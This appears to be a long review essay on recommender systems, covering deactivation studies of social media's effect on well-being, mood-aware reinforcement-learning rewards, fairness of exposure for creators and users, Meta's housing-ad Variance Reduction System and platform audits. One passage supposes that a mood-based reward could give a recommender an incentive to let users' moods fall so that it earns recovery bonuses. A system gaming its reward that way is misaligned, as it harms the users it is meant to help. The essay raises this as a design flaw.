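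Sceptics answer that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and that most studies of teenagers are correlational. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. In the election experiment, the researchers also analysed their data with the usual non-experimental methods, and the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The same problem weakens the sceptics' own evidence, since a correlation close to zero could hide a real harm.

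A second group of sceptics accepts that some teenagers suffer serious harm but denies that most do. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a commentary critical of recent jury verdicts, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority. Nesi adds that using the word precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. Techdirt also argues that broad bans would hurt the many young people whom social media helps.

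A 2025 study linked suicidal thoughts to increasingly addictive screen use, but not to screen time at age ten. This finding fits Nesi's view better than the view that every extra hour does damage, although this study is also correlational.

The election study, the strongest experiment of the past two years, provides some support for both sides. Young women, the group that critics worry about, improved after leaving Instagram, but the improvement was small. Among all 18- to 24-year-olds, the effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as the worsening in young people's scores on a distress scale between 2008 and 2022, which was 0.37 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues warn that this percentage is not a measure of Instagram's share of the national trend, because five extra weeks without one app is very different from a whole generation growing up with it.

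The participants in that study and in the collective-trap experiment were also all 18 or older, and a girl of 13 may react quite differently from a woman of 20. Social media probably does some harm to some young people, especially young women and those who already struggle, but the evidence does not establish that it caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health. A better test would assign whole schools or year groups to go without particular platforms, so that nobody had to leave alone, and follow the pupils for at least a year.

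### What leaving a platform reveals about its ranking

Even a perfect deactivation experiment would not show that a feed's ranking is harmful. Let $W$ be users' average well-being with no platform ($N$), with a chronological feed ($C$), with a feed that a myopic recommender ranks by engagement ($M$), and with a feed ranked by reinforcement learning over a long horizon ($L$). The effect of the whole platform is then

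$$W_L - W_N = (W_C - W_N) + (W_M - W_C) + (W_L - W_M)$$

A deactivation experiment estimates only the combined effect of being on a platform, engagement ranking and optimizing over a long horizon. A combined effect of −0.06 on well-being could consist of −0.10 from being on the platform, +0.04 from engagement ranking and nothing from the long horizon. Switching to a chronological feed would then make users less happy. But if the three effects were +0.05, −0.09 and −0.02, the switch would make the platform's overall effect positive.

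| Evidence | What differs between the groups or moments compared | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation experiments | One person's access to a platform | Using a platform does harm |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | A whole college's access, before the news feed | Using a platform does harm |
| Collective-trap experiment | Whether others leave as well | A platform's existence does harm |
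| Surveys of Twitter users | Whether the person has just used Twitter | Using a platform does harm (weakly) |
| Audit of Twitter's ranking | Ranked or chronological tweets | Ranking by engagement does harm |

The Twitter audit measured only readers' reactions to individual tweets, and a live test of five alternative rankings found no effect on overall well-being. Neither study compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, so neither shows whether reinforcement learning adds to the harm or reduces it. A months-long trial of short- and long-horizon feeds could reveal preference shifts, and it could also answer this question if researchers asked users about their mood.

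### Putting mood into the reward

Some researchers want to use reinforcement learning to improve people's mood. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, designed a system that normally ranks videos by predicted engagement. When a user has had three or more days of mostly negative or neutral emotions, a reinforcement learning program takes over. Its reward for showing video $a$ to a user in state $s$ is

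$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{eng}}(s,a) + \alpha R_{\text{emo}}(s,a) + \beta R_{\text{cause}}(s,a)$$

The first term is engagement. The second is a bonus of 1 when the user moves from a negative emotion to a neutral or positive one. The last rewards improvements in behaviour that a statistical analysis has identified as a cause of later emotions. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the last term is zero, a video with an engagement reward of 0.6 that lifts the user out of a negative emotion earns 1.6, more than a video with an engagement reward of 0.9 that doesn't.

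Jain and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated users over 30 days. Compared with ranking by engagement alone, it cut the average number of days in a negative state from 5.22 to 2.14, while the engagement reward fell by only 2.25%. In a separate test, users spent 14.98 days in a negative state with the full reward and 15.45 without its emotional part. Recovery was slightly faster without that part, at 7.74 days instead of 7.82. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first result, and they suggest that the emotional reward contributed little.

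A more basic problem is that the system infers emotions from engagement and never observes them. It labels users "happy" if they interact often and watch steadily, and "stressed" if their engagement drops sharply. Rewarding "happiness" defined this way largely rewards engagement. The system could also label a woman "stressed" because she stopped watching videos to phone her sister. The emotion predictor was 98.3% accurate, but only at recovering labels that the researchers had derived from users' behaviour.

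The bonus could also give the system an incentive to let users' moods fall, since it receives a bonus each time a user recovers from a low mood but none for a user who stays content. The simulated users' moods became steadier, so the system did not exploit this, but a more capable system might. Subtracting the same amount whenever a user's mood fell would remove most of the incentive.

Better measurement would make the privacy problem worse. A platform that could reliably detect low moods would have a daily record of when each user was most vulnerable, which advertisers could use to time their ads. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the risk of unintended emotional manipulation and call for user consent, transparency and controls.

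The choice of well-being measure also affects what a feed shows. A reward based on momentary mood would favour a clip of a dog on a skateboard over a friend's post about her father's death, although most people would want to see the friend's post.

A less intrusive option is to keep mood out of the reward and survey random groups of users about several kinds of well-being before adopting a new ranking. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would require roughly 4,400 people in each group. Large platforms already run much bigger tests to measure watch time.

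## Fairness to the people who post

A feed affects the people who post as well as those who scroll. A singer whose videos reach nobody may give up posting, however good the songs are. Exposure is the share of attention that an item or its author gets from its positions in feeds. Provider fairness means that a platform divides exposure fairly among the people who post.

Users look at the top of a list more than at the rest, so researchers give each position a weight. A common choice for rank $j$ is

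$$\text{exposure}(j) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.36 for sixth. Take two authors whose posts have a relevance of 0.50 and 0.49, where relevance is the probability that a user wants to see the post. A feed that sorts by relevance always puts the first author on top, so their exposures are 1 and 0.63. A 2% gap in merit becomes a 37% gap in attention.

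The same thing can happen to whole groups. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants: three men with relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorted by relevance, the men have an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less. (The 30% that Singh and Joachims give is roughly the difference between the two averages.)

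### Equal shares, earned shares and the worst-off

Equal exposure gives every author, or every group on average, the same attention. In the two-author example, a platform could achieve this by tossing a coin for first place, which gives each author an average exposure of about 0.815.

When exposure is proportional to merit, a slightly better post gets only slightly more attention. The first author would get 0.824 and the second 0.807, which requires putting the first author on top 52% of the time. Singh and Joachims extended this to longer lists with a method that calculates how often each item should appear in each position to make the list as useful as possible within the fairness rule, then draws rankings at random to match those frequencies.

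Exposure cannot always be exactly proportional to merit. If one post has a relevance of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the first deserves nine times the exposure, but second place still gets 63% as much exposure as first. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) therefore proposes a one-sided rule that stops the better post from getting more exposure than its merit justifies but allows the weaker one to.

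Max-min fairness makes the exposure of the worst-off author as large as possible. It differs from equality when total exposure can grow. For example, one ranking might give three authors 100 views each, while another attracts more visitors and gives them 400, 150 and 120. The second ranking is less equal but better under max-min fairness, because its worst-off author gets 120 views rather than 100.

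Users lose more from the coin toss when the posts differ more in relevance. If a list's usefulness is the sum of each post's relevance times its position weight, the coin toss lowers it by 0.2% when the posts' relevance is 0.50 and 0.49, but by 15% when it is 0.9 and 0.1. Sharing exposure therefore reduces usefulness least when the posts are almost equally relevant, which is also when giving nearly all the exposure to the top post is hardest to justify.

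### How a small gap grows

Platforms have to estimate relevance, usually from engagement. Suppose 100 people open a feed, and about half of those who look at either of the top two posts click on it. All 100 look at the first post, which gets 50 clicks, but only 63 look at the second, which gets 31. An engineer who ignores position would conclude that the second author is 38% less popular. Dividing exposure in proportion to these clicks would put the first author on top every time, the same ranking that produced the gap in clicks.

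Dividing clicks by exposure corrects this error, but it cannot help a post that nobody has seen. Chance also matters. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Pólya urn, a standard model of "rich get richer" effects. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one colour ends up with more than three-quarters of the urn, although the two started equal.

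A fairness rule does not necessarily stop this. *LTP-MMF* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of recommendations to 512 users. In every round, the system found the best possible trade-off between users' predicted preferences and max-min fairness. Unfairness still grew, and short lists made it worse. The model treated items it had not shown as rejected by users, so its predictions kept the least visible authors out of sight.

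Fairness between groups can also hide unfairness within them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, give an example with two popular items, A and B, and two obscure ones, C and D. The system must show two items at a time, one from each group. If users click D slightly more than C, D keeps getting the obscure group's place. After 100 rounds, the two groups have had equal exposure, but C may have had none. D is now popular and still benefits from a rule meant for obscure items.

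A longer planning horizon could help make recommenders fairer to the people who post. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that a recommender may need to give a disadvantaged group extra exposure now, even though this lowers engagement, so that the group attracts more engagement later. A recommender that optimizes only immediate engagement would never do this.

### Reinforcement learning with a fairness limit

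Ge and colleagues turned this idea into a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost and a limit on that cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. The system looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d$$

The reward $r_t$ is the number of recommended items that get a positive response, and the cost $c_t$ is the number that come from the popular group. The reward and the cost can have different discount factors, $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$. Designers set the limit $d$ by choosing the highest acceptable ratio $\alpha$ of popular to obscure exposure. Popular items may then fill at most $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the places, which is two places in a list of ten when $\alpha = 0.25$.

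The algorithm trains three networks. The first chooses items, the second predicts future positive responses, and the third predicts how much future exposure will go to popular items. At each update, the algorithm searches for a change to the policy that increases predicted responses without exceeding the limit. It keeps the new policy close to the old one because the predictions are unreliable for very different policies. If a change would exceed the limit, the algorithm makes it smaller.

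Ge and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from the MovieLens website, counting the 20% of films with the most exposure as popular. These are the results for lists of 20 films on the smaller of two datasets. Accuracy is a standard score that is higher when the films users went on to choose are nearer the top of the list.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Places given to popular films |
|---|---|---|
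| Most accurate non-sequential recommender | 6.5 | 100% |
| Standard recommender with Singh and Joachims' method | 4.4 | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, limit of 100% | 9.3 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning, limit of 80% | 7.1 | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, limit of 40% | 2.9 | 37% |

A limit of 100% allows every recommended film to be popular, so it has no effect. The high accuracy in that row comes from the learning method, not from fairness. Compared with that row, the 80% limit reduced accuracy by 24% and the 40% limit by 69%. On the larger dataset the losses were 20% and 45%, but popular films still took 61% of places under the 40% limit, so the method did not keep to the limit.

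These figures may overstate how much users lose. The test counts a recommendation as correct only if the user's record contains that film, and few records contain obscure films. A user might have loved an obscure film that no recommender had ever shown them, but the test would count recommending it as a mistake.

In a longer test of 400 successive recommendations, the groups changed as films gained or lost exposure. The reinforcement learning system kept exposure more equal than a version of Singh and Joachims' method that updated its groups only every 100 recommendations, although its results fluctuated more.

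Xu and colleagues address the lack of data about unseen items more directly. Their system maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t + \lambda \min_p \frac{e_p}{\gamma_p}$$

where $g_t$ is the total predicted preference for the items in list $t$, $e_p$ is author $p$'s accumulated exposure, $\gamma_p$ is a weight for that author, and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. The system also adds a bonus to items whose appeal is uncertain. A familiar post with a predicted value of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02 would lose to a new one with a predicted value of 0.15 and a bonus of 0.20. As users respond to the new post, the bonus shrinks and the post has to succeed on its merits. The method outperformed alternatives over the long run on three public datasets.

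Newer work reports less conflict between fairness and engagement. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning that accounts for each item's stage in its life cycle. On data from Kuaishou, its method earned 13.1% more cumulative reward than the best of 11 alternatives and divided exposure more fairly. On a second dataset, it earned 13.7% more reward. As with the two earlier methods, the results come only from recorded data, which cannot show whether creators would post more or users would stay.

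*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) goes further and trains a recommender to change users' tastes. The recommender gradually shows fewer popular items so that users learn to appreciate obscure ones. This needs the same justification as any other deliberate preference shift. A music platform that did this would be changing a listener's tastes for the benefit of unknown bands without her agreement, even if she was glad to have discovered them.

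### Targets for a week or a month

Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, prefer to leave the long-term goals to people. They argue that reinforcement learning is hard to apply on large platforms, hides important decisions and risks user tampering. In their approach, someone sets a target, such as giving local musicians half of all exposure over a month, and a controller works out how to meet it. For a single target $\tau$, the controller maximises

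$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t - \phi \max(0,\; \tau - s_T)$$

Here $u_t$ is the usefulness of ranking $t$, $s_T$ is the exposure the musicians have received by the end, and $\phi$ is the penalty per unit of shortfall. With $\phi = 0.2$, the controller gives up at most 0.2 units of usefulness to provide one more unit of exposure.

Targets that cover many feeds can sacrifice much less user value than rules for each feed. For example, suppose one listener values local songs at 0.6 and others at 0.5, while a second values local songs at 0.1 and others at 0.7. If each listener must hear local music half the time, their average values per song add up to 0.95. If only the overall share has to be half, the first can hear only local songs and the second none. The total is then 1.3, the same as with no target, because both listeners get what they like best.

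Brantley and colleagues tested three controllers on synthetic and real-world data, again without live users. One controller plans for predictable changes in who will visit. All three assume that the platform already knows how relevant each item is, an assumption that is least realistic for newcomers.

### What audits of creators' reach have found

The best evidence about live platforms concerns politics on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in participants' ranked and chronological feeds in summer 2023, about 268,500 from each type of feed.

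| Type of post | Change in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Conservative | +19.9% |
| Liberal | +3.1% |
| From political activists | +27.4% |
| From entertainment accounts | +21.5% |
| From news organisations | −58.1% |

The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Part of this gap arises because a chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes. But the gap is also consistent with a system that gives more attention to posts that already have many likes.

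Some of the extra exposure lasts. Gauthier and colleagues randomly moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and these users began to follow more conservative activists. After about seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of users who had never switched. The sample was small and the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that authors favoured by the ranking can gain followers who keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed.

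In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) asked why right-leaning accounts gained. They reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, and matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. A measure of how concentrated exposure was on a few accounts rose from 0.24 to 0.46.

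Accounts gained visibility if Musk replied to them or reposted them, or if they posted more agitating content. Once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for these factors and for verification status, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. This suggests that the ranking did not favour them for their politics as such. That does not make the outcome fair to left-leaning authors who lost reach, since attention from the platform's owner is not a form of merit.

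The tilt toward the right existed before Musk bought Twitter. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter experiment on about two million users, in which the ranking also amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. During the 2024 US election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 automated accounts to study posts from accounts they didn't follow, for which there is no chronological feed to use as a baseline. Right-leaning accounts again benefited most. The studies that compare ranked with chronological feeds measure the effect of ranking, but none of this work isolates an effect of reinforcement learning.

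Evidence about gender and race is much weaker. Hinchliffe (2025) wrote in *Fortune* about LinkedIn members who changed the gender on their profiles to see whether their posts would reach more people. Sifted, a European technology news site, quotes the founder Yvonne Jackson as saying that switching gender raised some members' reach and lowered others', and that her own reach rose immediately when she removed her ethnicity. According to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn replied that demographic settings do not determine reach and that comparing two posts side by side cannot prove bias.

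LinkedIn is right about the comparisons, because one person's reach can vary greatly between posts. But its answer doesn't settle whether the ranker responds to something associated with gender, such as topic or writing style. A convincing test would have many members post the same texts under randomly assigned profile settings.

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text in the same custom feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network. It found a statistically significant link between whether an author was new to a feed and how their copy ranked. Differences in wording cannot explain this link, but differences in the authors' followings or the exact time of posting might.

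### Reserving room for new posts

Some platforms set aside space for new content. In the version of OneRec that Kuaishou tested in Brazil, Wang and colleagues gave one of the specialised generators a fixed quota of candidates to fill with new videos. Later generators skip videos that earlier ones have chosen, so duplicates do not use up the quotas. The test compared 7.32% of devices with another 14.64% that used the older, single generator. The platform's measure of new-content distribution rose by 2.09%, and people also spent more time in the app.

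The test does not show that helping new videos increased usage, because the engineers added generators for watch time and sharing at the same time. The quota also applies only to the candidates, so later ranking stages can still place all the new videos too low for anyone to see. And because a new video need not come from a new author, a celebrity's latest clip could benefit from the quota as much as a beginner's first.

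LinkedIn has tried to help lesser-known members. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that LinkedIn had changed its feed after finding that small creators received almost no recognition. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes a later change to LinkedIn's suggestions of people to connect with, which gave less influential members a better chance of appearing without reducing engagement.

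*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports a clearer result from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, where a system reorders candidates to give the results a chosen gender balance. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no effect on business metrics. A recruiter may have dozens of almost equally suitable candidates, so changing their order makes the results little worse. Someone watching short videos may notice a much bigger difference between the best video and the tenth best.

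### Whose merit, and which groups

Exposure in proportion to merit is only as fair as the measure of merit. Singh and Joachims point out that the women's slightly lower relevance in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. The relevance estimates would then accurately predict employers' choices, and correcting for position would not change them. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes fairness measures that divide a group's exposure by its inferred relevance. If prejudice lowers the inferred relevance, the group's lower exposure will count as fair under such a measure.

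*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), written by researchers who worked at LinkedIn, separates the algorithm's bias from that of the people using it. This helps identify the source of unfairness, but a ranker can pass the paper's fairness test while users' prejudice still reduces some authors' exposure. To correct for that, a platform would need evidence of merit other than clicks, such as ratings from people who cannot see who wrote a post.

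*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) partly protects against runaway popularity by requiring posts of comparable relevance to get comparable exposure. A rule that only gave better posts more exposure would still let a tiny measured advantage grow. The stricter rule prevents this, but it cannot help an author whose measured relevance is already far too low.

Groups cause difficulties of their own. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, note that subgroups can be treated unfairly even when the larger groups are equal. With four subgroups of the same size, average exposure might look like this:

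| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Black | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Black women get a third less exposure than white women, but an audit by gender alone or race alone would find no gap. Checking every combination of gender, race, age and language soon leaves groups too small to measure reliably. Platforms also often don't know their users' race, and guessing it from names or photographs would create errors and a privacy problem.

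If platforms rely on what people declare about themselves, people can change what they declare to gain reach. The LinkedIn members who changed their listed gender did so as an experiment, but others would do it routinely if they knew it worked. Max-min fairness doesn't use demographic groups, but people can game it too. A platform that guaranteed every account some attention would reward anyone who split one account into fifty, including the content farms that Kuaishou's engineers have had to hold back.

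## Fairness among users

A feed can distribute attention fairly among the people who post and still serve some of its users badly. User-side fairness concerns what different groups of users receive from a recommender system. One form is equal quality, where the system chooses items about equally well for every group. Another is equal access, where each group has the same chance of seeing opportunities such as job and housing ads. A third is equal burden of harm, where no group suffers much more than the others from what the feed shows.

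A recommender system can treat two groups of users equally in one respect and unequally in another. Suppose men and women on a video app are equally happy with their feeds, but the app shows an ad for an electrician's apprenticeship to 30% of men and 10% of women because it has learned that men click on it more often. The women who miss the ad don't know to complain. Showing it to 20% of each group would equalize access to the ad, but the risk of harm could still differ. The app's diet videos, for example, might set off an eating disorder in one man in 1,000 and one woman in 100.

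Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* that a fair system treats all users equally, but a platform still has to decide what to equalise.

### The settlement over housing ads

The best-documented attempt to equalise access began in June 2022, when the US Justice Department brought its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The department alleged, among other things, that Meta's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex to decide who in an advertiser's chosen audience saw a housing ad.

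Meta settled at once. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to build a new delivery system for housing ads by the end of the year. If the department found the system inadequate, the lawsuit would go ahead. Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

"Variance" here has a special meaning. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the smallest share of an ad's showings that would have to move between groups for the audience that saw the ad to match the eligible one:

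$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |d_g - e_g|$$

Here $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the ad's showings and $e_g$ is its share of the eligible audience. If that audience is half men and half women, but 65% of showings go to men and 35% to women, then $V$ is half of 0.15 + 0.15, or 15%. To match the audience, 15 of every 100 showings would have to go to women instead of men. The settlement's main limit on $V$ is 10%.

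The eligible shares count ads seen over the past 30 days, not people. If an audience has 100 men and 100 women, but the men saw twice as many ads, the eligible shares are 67% men and 33% women, and an ad that goes to men two-thirds of the time has no variance. This is a realistic baseline for an ad auction, but it gives heavier users more weight.

The VRS also can't help anyone the advertiser left out of the audience. Meta therefore bars advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code.

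Showing each ad to the people most likely to click it can perpetuate existing disadvantages. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the example of women who have had fewer role models in physics and so express less interest in physics careers.

### How the controller adjusts bids

Ads compete in an auction each time Meta has a space to fill. In simplified form, the VRS changes an ad's score by a multiplier $m$:

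$$\text{total bid} = m \times \text{advertiser's bid} + \text{quality}$$

In a hypothetical auction, a housing ad with a bid of 2 and a quality score of 1 has a total score of 3 and loses to a rival ad with 3.4. Multiplying the housing ad's bid by $m = 1.5$ raises its total to 4, so it wins.

A controller trained with reinforcement learning decides when to raise the bid. It receives the direction of the ad's current skew and a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour, but not the user's gender or race. Meta says these summaries probably correlate to some extent with demographics. Some correlation is necessary, because the controller could not steer an ad towards women if women's and men's summaries looked the same.

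Meta measures skew only in batches, to protect privacy. It takes gender from what users report, estimates race from surnames and zip codes, and adds random noise to the counts. During training, the reward for a batch is the number of showings to under-served groups minus the number to over-served ones. If women are under-served and a batch of ten showings goes to seven women and three men, the reward is 4. A neural network learns to split the batch reward into each user's contribution, and the controller raises the bid for users whose predicted contribution is positive. It leaves bids for other users unchanged or, in a stronger version, lowers them. Separate controllers for gender and race vote on each bid, and a tie counts as a vote against raising it.

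Timmaraju and colleagues point out that the controller's choices don't affect which user comes next, so taking the best immediate action is enough. Reinforcement learning was still useful because the feedback was delayed, noisy and aggregated. The VRS shows that a platform can use reinforcement learning for fairness, but it provides no evidence about long horizons.

### What the system achieved

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the VRS in a simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's live ads. The table shows the drop in the share of housing ads that exceeded the 10% limit.

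| | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raising and lowering bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These reductions are relative. If 40 of every 100 ads had exceeded the limit for gender, a 76% cut would leave about 10. The weaker results for race are unsurprising, because the system has to estimate race and balance four groups instead of two.

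Guidehouse, the consulting firm serving as outside reviewer, confirmed that Meta had met its first targets. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 showings, 89.7% were within the 10% limit for sex (the target was 82.6%) and 77.2% were within it for estimated race (the target was 72.2%). The Justice Department had set higher targets for the end of 2023, 91.7% for sex and 81.0% for estimated race.

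Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs, as Imana, Shen and colleagues note in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the first fully independent test of the system.

Each ad ran twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. The ads were for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads. Each ad had a budget of $20 for 24 hours and an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

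The 36 pairs of ads confirmed that the VRS reduces skew. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every ad was over the 10% limit without the VRS and under it with the VRS. Gender skew was smaller to begin with, and 15 of 18 ads were already within 5%. This check is partly circular because outsiders can't see Meta's eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the VRS, so those ads were bound to be fairly close to the estimates. The test shows that the VRS moves very different ads towards a common split, but it doesn't show whether Meta chose the right split.

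### What it cost advertisers and users

With the VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Meta had written that the kind of multiplier the VRS uses does not necessarily change what advertisers pay for an ad. That may be true of a single auction, but in these tests advertisers reached fewer people for the same money.

Some of the greater equality came from levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Showing a housing ad to fewer people in both groups would not help those looking for a flat.

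The settlement permits levelling down because it doesn't require Meta to maintain the total number of showings. Another weakness is that it counts showings rather than viewers. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the ad's variance is zero.

The settlement also counts every ad equally, regardless of size, so an 81% target allows the largest 19% of ads to miss the limit for race. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that about 79% of all showings would then escape the limit. They describe this as a loophole and do not claim that Meta uses it. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) acknowledges that the fewer showings an ad gets, the fewer chances the system has to correct its delivery.

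Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal delivery, however. Advertisers also rarely know the race of their audience, so they generally couldn't split budgets this way themselves, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. The result suggests that much of the VRS's cost came from the way Meta built it, though it doesn't prove that splitting budgets is the best method.

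### Beyond housing, and after June 2026

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad.

| How they declared the ad | Showings that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

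By their estimate, a fair share was 42%, so the ads declared as job or credit ads stayed over the 10% limit. The test covered only one product and three audiences, but the large contrast suggests that the VRS did much less where no court required results.

Court oversight of the housing system ran only until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from the reviewer, the latest from October 2024. In mid-2026, Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for developers still had special targeting rules for ads in categories such as employment. Those rules restrict whom an advertiser can target. They don't show how the auction treats the ads afterwards, so it is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS or holds it to the same limits.

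### Bias learned from quick reactions

A feed can skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser doesn't want it to, because it can learn the skew from its users. People tend to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in considered ones, and a feed collects billions of snap decisions.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), algorithms trained on people's more automatic choices were more biased. The researchers then audited two parts of Facebook in the United States and India. The News Feed, which learns from fast scrolling, favoured posts by friends from the user's own group. Friend suggestions, which learn from the slower decision of whether to add someone, showed no detectable bias of this kind.

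The two systems differ in many ways besides speed, so the audit alone can't establish that fast behaviour caused the difference. The laboratory result makes that explanation more plausible. If it is right, a white user who would never choose to see less of her Black friends may see less of them anyway, because she pauses slightly more often on other posts. Ranking can then turn this slight difference into a large one, as it does between two authors of nearly equal merit.

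This problem concerns which behaviour a system learns from, so it can affect both myopic and long-horizon recommenders. Giving more weight to deliberate actions might reduce it, but these actions are much rarer, so the system would have less data to learn from.

### Users with unusual tastes

A recommender learns most about the most common tastes. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2020) grouped listeners on the music site Last.fm by how mainstream their tastes were, and found that the least mainstream group got the worst recommendations. Speakers of smaller languages probably face a similar problem, because there are fewer posts in their language and fewer people whose clicks could help the system rank those posts.

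Ordinary testing can widen the gap between well-served and badly served users. Suppose a new model improves recommendations by 1% for 95% of users and worsens them by 15% for the other 5%. The average improves by 0.2%, so the platform adopts the model. If some of the badly served users then leave, average satisfaction among those who remain rises again.

Using demographic data to fill the gaps can help a group on average but fail its less typical members. Jin and colleagues mention that a music service may use age because young people tend to like hip-hop more than older people do. A 70-year-old woman who loves hip-hop would be better off if the service didn't know her age.

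Designers can instead change what the system maximises. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of objectives with an adjustable concern for the worst-off. If $x$ is what a user gets from the system, the system maximises the sum over users of

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{or } \log x \text{ when } \alpha = 1$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain total. As $\alpha$ grows, the worst-off count for more, until in the limit only they matter.

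Suppose one policy gives each majority user a utility of 10 and each minority user 2, while another gives them 6 and 5. If each group counts once, the first policy has the higher total utility (12 against 11), but the second has the higher sum of logarithms (3.4 against 3.0). If each person counts once and the minority is 5% of users, the first policy has the higher average logarithm (2.2 against 1.8). Small groups therefore get little protection from a moderate $\alpha$ unless designers treat them as groups, which again requires deciding which groups to recognise.

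### Harm that averages hide

If a feed lowers the well-being of 10% of its users by 0.45 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 0.05, its average effect is zero. An experiment that measures only the average effect would miss the harm to the 10%, even if the measurement were perfect.

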